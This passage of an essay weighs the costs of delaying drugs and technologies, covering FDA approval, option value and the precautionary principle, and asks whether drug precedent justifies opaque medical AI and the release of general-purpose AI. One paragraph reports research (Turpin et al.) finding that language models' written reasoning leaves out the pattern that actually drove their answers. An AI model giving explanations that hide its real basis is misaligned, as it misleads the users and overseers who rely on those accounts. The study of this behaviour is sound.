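Wrongful approval is usually easier to see than wrongful delay. A patient injured by an approved drug can be identified, and has a doctor and often a lawyer. But when someone dies for lack of an unapproved drug, the disease seems to be the cause, and the family may never learn that a treatment existed. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), which argues that the FDA is far too cautious, says that such people lie in an "invisible graveyard".

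Officials respond to this difference. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, as saying he couldn't find one case of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings about approvals were too frequent to count. Henry Miller led the FDA's review of the first human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria, and in 1982 the drug was ready for approval within months. He recalled that his supervisor found the evidence convincing but hesitated to sign, saying, "Think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." This account comes from *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page on a site that campaigns for a weaker FDA.

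Schmidt's remark is out of date. In February 2026 the Senate Aging Committee devoted a hearing, *From Regulator to Roadblock* (2026), to complaints that the FDA obstructs new treatments. According to a statement quoted in Fierce Pharma's *'Like talking to a brick wall'*, the agency had sent at least 23 letters since the start of 2025 declining to approve therapies for rare diseases. In July a member of the House criticised the agency in a statement for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Patients notice a delay when a particular drug exists and they have organised to get it. People who would have benefited from a drug that no company thought worth developing still go unnoticed.

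### What have delays cost?

The best-known attempt to measure this cost is the economist Sam Peltzman's study of the 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs were effective. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs. His counts, reproduced in teaching notes from Stanford University, show an average of 42 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He estimated what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients, beyond their price, and found that this loss far exceeded the money the law saved patients from wasting on useless drugs. He put the net effect at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

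Policy experts reacted very coldly to such calculations, according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website, and economists argued over the method. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment under the same title as Peltzman's paper, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*.

Peltzman compared the years before the law with the years after it, so his result is open to the same objection as Semmelweis's. Thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors as well as Congress, and the companies and doctors might have become more cautious even without a new law. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, where the rules were looser, but the decline was smaller there, so the American law probably caused only part of the American decline. Peltzman's estimate of waste is also doubtful, because it relied partly on what people went on buying, and doctors had kept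 prescribing many older products that the FDA later judged ineffective.

The effects of individual delays are also hard to measure. Pandolfi writes that a three-year American delay in approving beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, may have led to about 30,000 preventable deaths. American caution also kept out practolol, a beta blocker that British doctors prescribed widely from 1970. Its maker restricted its use in 1975 because it had damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, sometimes fatally.

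In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. In the same year, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. Faster reviews therefore seem to have done some harm but, on these estimates, more good. *Peltzman Revisited*, by the economist Casey Mulligan, makes a similar case for the quick approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 and calls its net benefits unprecedented.

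All these studies measure the losses from waiting for trials and paperwork. The losses from waiting until a drug's mechanism is understood would presumably have been much larger, but nobody has measured them because no drug regulator has required that as a general rule. Such a rule would have kept aspirin off the market from 1899 until at least 1971, and would still be keeping lithium from psychiatric patients.

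### How strict should approval be?

The FDA generally accepts a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass its trial, whether the drug treats baldness or cancer. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the figure should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. An earlier version under the same title, by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), describes the method in detail.

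They suppose that a drug is equally likely to work or to be useless with side effects. A trial gives the drug to *n* patients and a placebo or existing treatment to another *n*. It passes a useless drug with probability α and fails a working one with probability β. *N* people have the disease. The expected cost of the trial and the decision is then

½ × (*N* × *c*₁ × α + *n* × *c*₁) + ½ × (*N* × *c*₂ × β + *n* × γ × *N* × *c*₂)

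The first bracket covers a useless drug. Each person who takes it suffers side effects of size *c*₁, and *n* people take it during the trial whatever the outcome. The second bracket covers a working drug. Each person who is denied it suffers *c*₂, the severity of the disease, and each extra patient in the trial delays the drug slightly for everybody, at a rate of γ = 0.00004. The researchers took both values from a national study of illness, on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death, and set *c*₁ at 0.07 for every drug. A computer can then find the trial size and the threshold α that minimize the total harm.

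| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best threshold (α) | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 2,414 |

In the published version, Isakov and colleagues give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this analysis, the FDA is much too strict about the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lenient about milder ones. A dying patient loses little by trying a drug that fails but may lose years of life by missing one that works.

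The results depend heavily on the assumption that half of all tested drugs work. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best threshold would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%, so a trial would hardly screen the drugs. If only 10% worked, the same formula would give roughly 4%, near the FDA's usual figure. A known mechanism that makes success more likely therefore justifies a looser threshold. The model also leaves out the price of useless drugs and the difficulty of recruiting patients to test a better drug once a poor one is on sale. Its ranking of diseases is more believable than any single percentage.

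The FDA has started to accept some of this thinking. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes draft guidance from the same year on trials that formally combine new results with earlier evidence, and stresses that companies using these methods must do more to justify the design in advance.

### A model of the choice

The same approach can be applied to waiting for an explanation. Suppose that people could release a new technology today or hold it back for some years while researchers try to find out how it works. Let the units be lives:

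| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the technology is harmful | 0.1 |
| *B* | Lives it saves each year if it is not harmful | 100 |
| *T* | Years of waiting | 3 |
| *u* | Chance that waiting brings understanding | 1 |
| *H* | Deaths it causes each year if it is harmful | 500 |
| *D* | Years before somebody notices and withdraws it | 2 |
| *I* | Irreversible harm: later deaths that withdrawal can't prevent | 0 |

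If the technology is safe, waiting costs *B* × *T* lives. If it is harmful, releasing it costs *H* × *D* + *I*. Waiting avoids that loss only if researchers come to understand the technology in time, because otherwise people release it anyway after *T* years and suffer the same harm later. Releasing now is therefore better on average when

(1 − *p*) × *B* × *T* > *u* × *p* × (*H* × *D* + *I*)

With the numbers in the table, the left side is 0.9 × 100 × 3 = 270 and the right side is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so releasing is better. If the technology also does lasting damage that will eventually kill 2,000 more people, as a slow poison might, the right side becomes 0.1 × 3,000 = 300 and waiting is better. But if there is only an even chance that three years of research will explain the technology, the right side falls to 150 and releasing is better again.

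With the lasting damage included, waiting three years is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%, which scientists can rarely promise. It may be more natural to ask whether to wait one more year. Waiting a year would lead to 90 deaths on average and could save 300 lives, so researchers would need at least a 30% chance of finding the explanation in that time. Nobody would put the chance that high for lithium, even after seven decades of research.

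The model doesn't discount the future, so a life saved in three years counts as much as one saved today. It counts one person's gain as offsetting another's loss, although the people who benefit from a technology may not be the ones it injures. It also assumes that understanding a technology always reveals whether it is harmful. The cardiologists who gave flecainide to heart attack patients thought they understood it, so a realistic *u* should be lower than the chance of finding a plausible theory. But a delay can also reveal a danger without explaining it, as happened with thalidomide in the United States. When *u* includes this possibility, a year of careful trials may raise *u* more than a year of laboratory research.

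Research can continue after a product goes on sale. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) defend human understanding as one of the main purposes of science, but they would still let people use a treatment that trials have shown to work. They would record it as verified but not yet understood and give priority to explaining it. They add that people who use what nobody understands are less able to foresee problems, object to them or correct them, a drawback the model leaves out. They also concede that explaining a treatment that works uses money that could go toward finding another.

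The calculation is easy for handwashing. Washing might chap a doctor's hands, so *H* was tiny and *I* was practically zero, while *B* was about 200 lives a year in one clinic. Even a doctor who thought Semmelweis was probably wrong should therefore have washed their hands.

### Keeping options open

Economists had already shown why irreversible harm should be treated separately. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, independently showed that postponing an irreversible project can be right even if it looks worthwhile on average.

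Suppose a dam is equally likely to be worth 100 or to do damage worth 80. On average it is worth 10, so a planner who had to decide today would build it. But if engineers will know in a year which case they are in, the planner can wait and build only in the good case. That plan is worth 50 on average, less the benefits lost during the year. Economists call the extra value of waiting option value, and it exists here because a flooded valley can't be restored. If people could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, the planner could build now and remove the dam if it proved harmful.

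In the model of release, the right-hand side is the option value, which is the harm people avoid by still being able to say no. It is zero if *u* is zero, because keeping a choice open doesn't help if nobody will ever know more. A maker that can stop a technology quickly reduces *D* but not *I*.

Arrow and Fisher could assume that an undeveloped valley would still be there next year, but some sick patients will die before then. For them the harm of delay is irreversible too, so a rule that counts only the lasting harms of release will be biased towards waiting.

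### The precautionary principle

Many environmental treaties and laws include some version of the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further. They wanted precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established the causes, and they wanted the activity's supporters to bear the burden of proof.

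In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the stronger version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance, because regulating one risk usually creates others, which the principle also forbids. Banning a new drug may protect people from its side effects but leave them to die of the disease. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people focus on the danger that comes to mind most easily and overlook the other. Schmidt saw the same imbalance in congressional hearings.

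Semmelweis's case fits Sunstein's criticism. Handwashing was a simple precaution against a deadly threat whose cause nobody had established, so the precautionary principle would have supported it. But a doctor who feared the chlorine could have used the same principle to demand proof that the washing was safe.

Sunstein still supported extra caution about irreversible losses and about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided people also count the downsides of that caution. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel defends a broader version of the principle with a similar limit, which is that nobody may use a version of it to recommend a precaution that the same version would rule out. Once both sides accept such limits, they mostly disagree about the sizes of *p*, *I* and *B*.

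Precaution can also mean acting against a harm before anyone can explain it. Wilde (2024), in *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis*, recalls that Britain's Royal College of Physicians concluded in 1962 that smoking causes lung cancer and suggested public education and limits on smoking in public places. The mechanism was still only plausible in 1976, so a government that had waited for an established mechanism would have delayed warning smokers by at least fourteen years.

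### Learning by waiting or by using

Economists have recently applied these ideas to AI, with conflicting results. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity in many industries but might cause a disaster. Society gradually learns how likely the disaster is. They find that industries should usually adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as disaster comes to seem less likely. If a more powerful version could do more damage, faster technical progress can be a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly because other people bear part of the damage.

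Joshua Gans (2024) argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the case for delay depends on how society learns about harms. If it learns mainly by using AI, delaying adoption also delays the knowledge society was waiting for. Gans finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

In terms of the model above, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that *u* grows while people wait, and Gans assumes that it hardly does. Either may be right, depending on the harm. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether an AI model will explain how to make a poison, but not how talking to a model every night for a year affects lonely teenagers.

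Even when using a technology is the best way to learn about it, people can start with a small release. In the example with lasting damage, immediate release leads to 300 deaths on average, and waiting three years for an explanation that is certain to come leads to 270. Suppose the makers release the technology to 5% of its users for two years, which is long enough to reveal any harm. If it is safe, the other 95% miss two years of benefits, which adds an average of 0.9 × 100 × 2 × 0.95 = 171 deaths. If it is harmful, only 5% of the damage occurs, which adds an average of 15. The total is 186 deaths, fewer than with either alternative. But this works only if the harm is common enough to show up among so few users and the damage shrinks with their number. If a single copy could do all of the lasting damage, a trial with 5% of users would be about as dangerous as full release.

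## Does the practice with drugs justify medical AI that cannot explain itself?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London, of Carnegie Mellon University, cited aspirin and lithium in defense of opaque AI in medicine. Many doctors and ethicists wanted hospitals to use only tools whose answers could be explained, even if other tools were more accurate. London thought such a rule would lead to more deaths.

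### London's argument

People expect experts to give reasons because experts in some fields can. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter and can calculate their effects. London argues that medicine is different. Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials, doctors adjust the treatment using judgement they may not be able to explain.

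London adds that medical theories are often less reliable than the trials that test them. Besides high-dose chemotherapy and beta-carotene, he cites radical mastectomy. Surgeons removed as much tissue as possible because they believed this would stop breast cancer from returning, and it took a series of trials to show they were wrong. Doctors who insist on a good explanation may therefore choose a worse treatment.

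He also doubts that explaining a model's answers would reveal much about disease. Training finds patterns in records, and these patterns need not be causes. One hospital model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of readmission, but that link doesn't tell a doctor how to prevent readmission.

If explanations are worth so little, accuracy should matter more. Suppose clinics screen 100,000 people with diabetes, of whom 5,000 have eye disease. An opaque model that detects 95% of cases misses 250 people, and a readable one that detects 90% misses 500. Anyone who prefers the readable model should be able to name a benefit that makes up for missing 250 more people. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no evidence of such a benefit.

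London's defence of opaque models depends on a good deal of testing, and he doesn't think a high score is enough. He wants developers to test each model on data from several places and then compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health. He thinks hospitals should use a model only for tasks on which it has passed these tests, and should keep checking it.

### The pneumonia model

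In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did best. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it rated the first as the higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler statistical formula. But another of the models consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

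Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent patients with both straight to intensive care, where they did better than pneumonia patients in general. The researchers suspected that the neural network had picked up the same pattern, along with others they couldn't see, so they chose the simpler formula. Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, described this with colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

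Critics of opaque AI see the case as a narrow escape. A doctor who trusted the network might have sent asthma patients home, away from the care that was keeping them alive. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the danger. The test records came from the same hospitals and also showed asthma patients surviving more often, so the test would have counted the low risk rating as correct.

London replies that the network correctly estimated how likely patients were to die if they received the usual care, and that with this care asthma patients were less likely to die. The mistake would have been to use that estimate to predict what would happen to them at home. The FDA guards against a similar mistake when it approves a drug for one indication only. London's remedy is to test a model for the exact decision it will inform.

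That remedy would probably have worked, but a trial in which the network decided which patients to send home could have harmed some of those with asthma. The researchers found the problem without such a trial, by reading a rule. They recognized it because the rule looked absurd to anyone who knew about asthma. If the rule had been wrong but plausible, doctors might have trusted it more because they could read it, as cardiologists trusted their theory about extra heartbeats.

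Caruana and colleagues later built a readable model that adds up a separate score for each factor, such as age or asthma, and for some pairs of factors. Doctors can inspect and correct each score. The researchers tested the model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 86% of the time, slightly better than the opaque models they tested. London's arithmetic gives no reason to prefer an opaque model when a readable one is just as accurate.

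### What doctors do with the answer

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, agree that the comparison with drugs is a powerful argument against banning opaque AI. But they deny that a more accurate tool is always better for patients, because a diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it sensibly. Doctors may ignore a tool they can't understand or follow it when they shouldn't.

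An invented example shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose doctors working alone misdiagnose 100 of every 1,000 patients. An opaque tool would correct 60 of these mistakes but add 20 new ones. A readable tool would correct only 50 and add 25.

| Who decides | Mistakes per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 100 |
| Opaque tool alone | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| Readable tool alone | 50 + 25 = 75 |
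| Doctors who accept half of the opaque tool's corrections, good or bad | 70 + 10 = 80 |
| Doctors who use the readable tool's reasons to accept 80% of its good corrections and 20% of its bad ones | 60 + 5 = 65 |
| Doctors who accept 80% of the readable tool's corrections, good or bad | 60 + 20 = 80 |

The less accurate tool leads to fewer mistakes than the opaque one if its reasons help doctors tell good advice from bad, but not if they merely make the tool more persuasive. In this example the opaque tool would do best with no doctor involved, so the case for a tool that gives reasons is strongest where doctors will keep the final say.

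The evidence on which of these happens is mixed. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", which finds that people tend to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well, and more so when they find the program opaque. But one of the main experiments they rely on was about recommending jokes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how the model worked followed its good advice no more closely than the others, and they were worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at.

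Doctors may also want different things from a tool. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues describe, some pathologists wanted the most accurate answer, while others only wanted the software to point out suspicious areas for them to judge themselves. A pathologist in the second group might reasonably give up some accuracy to know why the software picked an area.

Some failures of a medical AI system would occur even if its diagnoses could be explained. When Emma Beede and colleagues (2020) studied a Google retina model in Thai clinics, the system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to read, often because the rooms were badly lit. Some patients then had to travel to a specialist for no medical reason. A trial in ordinary clinics could reveal this kind of problem.

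Hatherley and colleagues also question whether doctors have to choose between accuracy and readability. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that readable models can usually match opaque ones on data such as test results and medical histories. She would allow an opaque model in high-stakes decisions only after someone had shown that no readable one could do as well. That seems a fair burden for developers who work with tables of patient data. It is harder to meet with X-rays, where opaque networks have long dominated, though researchers have built some readable image models without losing much accuracy.

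### Explanations after the fact

Developers can also leave an opaque model as it is and add a second program to explain its answers. The program might change parts of an X-ray, measure how the diagnosis changes, and colour the areas that affected it most. Or it might fit a simple formula that gives nearly the same answers as the model for similar patients.

Boris Babic, Sara Gerke and colleagues (2021) warned against these methods in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*. The second program only approximates the first. If a simple formula agrees with the model for 95% of patients, any given patient may be among the other 5%. Even when the two agree, the formula's reasons may not be the ones that produced the diagnosis. Small changes to the input can also produce quite different explanations. Babic and colleagues thought regulators should focus on proper clinical trials instead of requiring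 such explanations.

Hatherley and colleagues made similar criticisms in 2022. A coloured patch on a breast scan shows which area influenced the model's result but not why, which is little help to a doctor who disagrees with the result. Hatherley has since defended these explanations in the *Hastings Center Report*, with Lauritz Munch and Jens Christian Bjerring. They accept that the explanations are approximate but argue that doctors can still use them to learn how a model tends to behave, catch some of its mistakes and justify their own decisions. If the coloured area covers a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, for instance, a doctor has good reason to distrust the diagnosis, even if the colouring is imprecise.

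An experiment with 457 American clinicians supports this defence only weakly. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked them to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure, and without help they were right 73% of the time. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with X-rays coloured to explain its output. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. The coloured X-rays should have helped them see that something was wrong, but their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could be due to chance.

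The reasons a language model writes out for its answer can omit what actually determined that answer, even though they make the model seem less opaque. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct option was always listed first. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

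### What patients can reasonably ask

A patient may want reasons even if they don't improve accuracy. Someone deciding whether to have surgery may want to know why the doctor suspects cancer, partly to judge whether the doctor has overlooked something.

The drug precedent only partly answers this question. A psychiatrist can tell a patient that nobody knows how lithium works, describe what happened to people who took it, and ask for consent. The patient then knows what matters most for the decision. But a diagnostic model, unlike lithium, produces a conclusion about the patient, who might know a fact that would change it, such as an old scar that looks like disease on a scan. If nobody can say what the model relied on, the patient doesn't know which facts to mention.

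Some recommendations also depend on what a patient values. In *Computer knows best?* (2019), the ethicist Rosalind McDougall pointed out that a program that ranks cancer treatments by expected survival gives priority to a longer life. A patient might prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. Greater accuracy can't settle that disagreement, but the developer can at least state what the ranking is meant to achieve without explaining every calculation.

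Patients may care less about explanations than ethicists do. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of two citizens' juries whose members were less likely to favor explanations over accuracy in health care than in other settings. This supports London's view, although people who accept opaque AI in general may feel differently after a diagnosis they think is wrong.

### Is this a double standard?

Doctors cannot always explain their judgments either. A radiologist who notices a tumour at a glance may not know exactly which features of the image revealed it. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argued that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than humans can provide, since humans are frequently mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, people chose which of two faces they found more attractive, and the researchers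 then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many gave reasons for preferring the face they had actually rejected.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) replied by defending the double standard. They argue that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people, and give automated driving as an example.

There are good reasons to treat a doctor and a model differently. Colleagues have a rough idea of how a tired or inexperienced doctor goes wrong, since they have been tired and inexperienced themselves. A model may fail in a way no doctor would, for instance because a clinic has bought a new camera. A fault in a popular model can also affect every hospital that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Doctors can also lose their licences.

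Most of these differences are reasons to test a model more thoroughly than a doctor, and a model is also easier to test. A radiologist couldn't read 100,000 extra scans in a week, or read the same scan 50 times without remembering it. Doctors' opacity weakens the demand for explanations but doesn't excuse a developer who has done little testing.

### How well have companies tested these devices?

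Since 2016, US law has exempted certain software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device, provided that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, even if its reasoning can be reviewed. An opaque product will therefore usually be regulated by the FDA as a device, but the company doesn't have to make it explainable. In 2024 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published transparency principles for such devices, which advised developers to describe a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available, logic". The FDA's rule on drug labels likewise doesn't require a drug's mechanism to be known.

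But the FDA requires far less clinical evidence for most devices than for drugs. More than nine in ten AI devices have reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows, often without a new clinical trial, that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. By July 2025 the agency's public database listed over 1,250 AI-enabled devices, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025).

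Researchers have found little testing on patients in the FDA's public summaries of medical AI devices. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) looked at 130 devices from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, companies reported only retrospective studies, which ran the software on old records or images. In a later review of 903 devices, Daniel Windecker and colleagues (2025) found clinical performance studies for 505. Only 41 of these studies were prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and only 12 were randomised. Companies may have run other studies that the summaries leave out, but doctors can't use those studies to judge a device unless the results are available to them.

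A retrospective study can show that software finds tumours in scans of patients whose diagnoses doctors already know. But the pneumonia network would have passed such a study easily, and a study of old records doesn't show how doctors will use the software's answers. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA has noted that such tests can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will perform in practice.

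Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) examined recalls of 950 AI devices. Sixty of the devices had been involved in 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical testing were more likely to be recalled, though they may differ from tested devices in other ways. A recall is often a software correction and doesn't necessarily mean that patients were hurt. Still, many of these faults appeared so early that better testing might have found them.

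Developers can test opaque AI as strictly as a drug. IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Before the FDA authorised it in 2018, its maker ran a prospective study of 900 people at ten primary care sites. The device detected 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and gave a negative result to 91% of those who didn't.

In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers went further and randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With the AI, doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% fewer scans to read. Finding more cancers helps nobody if the extra ones would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, enough to show that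 the AI group was not worse off.

London's comparison with drugs supports the AI in the Swedish trial well, but it gives much less support to a device that its maker has tested only on old scans. For most AI devices, nobody has published evidence comparable to the trials behind drugs such as lithium.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

Most devices in these reviews do one narrow task, such as measuring a tumour. Generative AI produces text or images and can respond to almost anything a patient types. MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way. The consultancy Innolitics, which helps companies get devices authorised, describes a partial exception in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). In December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from UpDoc that talks with patients but follows a fixed protocol underneath.

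On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not even draft guidance, and the agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas. The law firm Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that a formal policy could be months or years away.

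The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function on two scales. One runs from giving neutral information, through urging the user to do something and acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. Innolitics lists some of the agency's examples:

| What the software does | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether chest pain needs emergency care |
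| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A device that is really telling patients what to do doesn't move down the scale by adding "talk to your doctor". Sending too many people to hospital counts as a harm, as does sending too few. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA notes that even neutral information can be risky if users can't independently tell whether it is correct. So the agency would treat an answer that nobody can check as a reason for more caution, but not as a reason to refuse the device.

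Generative AI is also too flexible for the usual way of testing software, in which engineers try a representative sample of inputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency's concern that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large". The FDA suggests borrowing from the way medicine assesses doctors. Examiners set exams, watch the doctor at work and check again later, without testing the doctor on every possible patient.

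In the version for software, developers would begin with benchmarks, standard sets of test questions and cases. Innolitics lists ten areas, including recognising emergencies, resisting attempts to push the device outside its role, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and giving consistent answers to differently worded questions. None of the ten requires the developer to explain how the model reaches its answers. Developers would have to test the finished product, because instructions, safeguards and screen design can change how the underlying model performs.

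They would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions. The FDA lists five methods, starting with tests on real patients' past data. In shadow deployment, the device runs alongside normal care but doctors don't see its answers. In the other three, trained actors play patients, clinicians judge the device's answers in real cases, or researchers run a prospective study, which could be randomised. The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study.

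The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a medical student who passes a hard exam has usually also learned to talk to worried people and notice when one looks very ill, while software that passes may lack those skills. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in Britain. The language models in the study, now old, named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people without them. Many left out important details or misunderstood the answers. A newer model might ask better questions, but a developer would have to test it with real users to find out.

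The agency received more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but objects to the idea of general "competency". Like London, it wants developers to test the particular tasks a device will perform. It also fears that a small difference in how a reviewer classifies a device could greatly change what the company must do.

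*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want the law to hold developers responsible for safety and performance. They argue that developers are best placed to evaluate the tools. This makes particular sense for opaque devices, since a doctor who can't see why a device gave an answer is unlikely to spot a hidden fault. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question how far the FDA's authority covers software that does a doctor's job.

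### Less evidence before release, more after it

The FDA also asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty about a generative device's benefits and risks before release, if the company monitors the device more closely afterwards. WSGR describes three kinds of monitoring. The company could repeat the original benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the underlying model, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for falling performance as its patients or data change.

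Innolitics, whose clients would save money under this exchange, strongly favours it. It argues that a study before release tests one version of a device on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. This holds only for failures that monitoring can detect. Lenz (2026) also points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered device makers a similar exchange before and, in her experience, has been reluctant to follow through.

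The agency may be becoming less reluctant. In December 2025 it announced TEMPO, a pilot for digital devices that treat certain chronic conditions. Companies in the pilot can ask the FDA not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect data on patients. In September 2026 the news-summary site Yesil Science reported, in *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), that the federal government was letting medical AI reach patients first, with its safety to be proved later.

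Reviewing a sample of conversations can find common mistakes but not rare ones. If clinicians check 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous advice, they can use the rule of three to exclude only rates above about 1 in 100. A device that holds a million conversations a year could still give dangerous advice in nearly 10,000 of them. To exclude rates above 1 in 10,000, the clinicians would have to read about 30,000 conversations without finding any dangerous advice.

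Companies would also see only the conversation, not what happened to the patient afterwards. Someone who gets a rash from a drug may report it, but someone whom a device wrongly reassures about chest pain may die of a heart attack at home, and the family may never connect the death with the device. Companies would need to link conversations to later medical records to find such cases, and even then they couldn't tell how many of these patients would have gone to hospital without the device.

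A hospital group could answer that last question by introducing a device gradually. It could draw lots to decide which clinics get the device in the first six months and which get it later, then compare the health of patients at the two sets of clinics during those six months. This would be a randomised trial, although it would start after the device went on sale.

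## Does the practice with drugs also justify releasing general-purpose AI?

Researchers can test a diagnostic device in a randomized trial because everyone agrees what the device is for. A general-purpose model such as Claude or ChatGPT may assess a rash in one conversation and write a computer program in the next. The comparison with aspirin and lithium still partly holds, since people can observe what such a model does without knowing why. But drug trials produce good evidence only under conditions that regulators can usually take for granted. The drug stays the same and can't detect that it is in a trial, its maker names a use for it, and researchers can compare an outcome that matters between people who take it and people who don't.

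### A product that keeps changing

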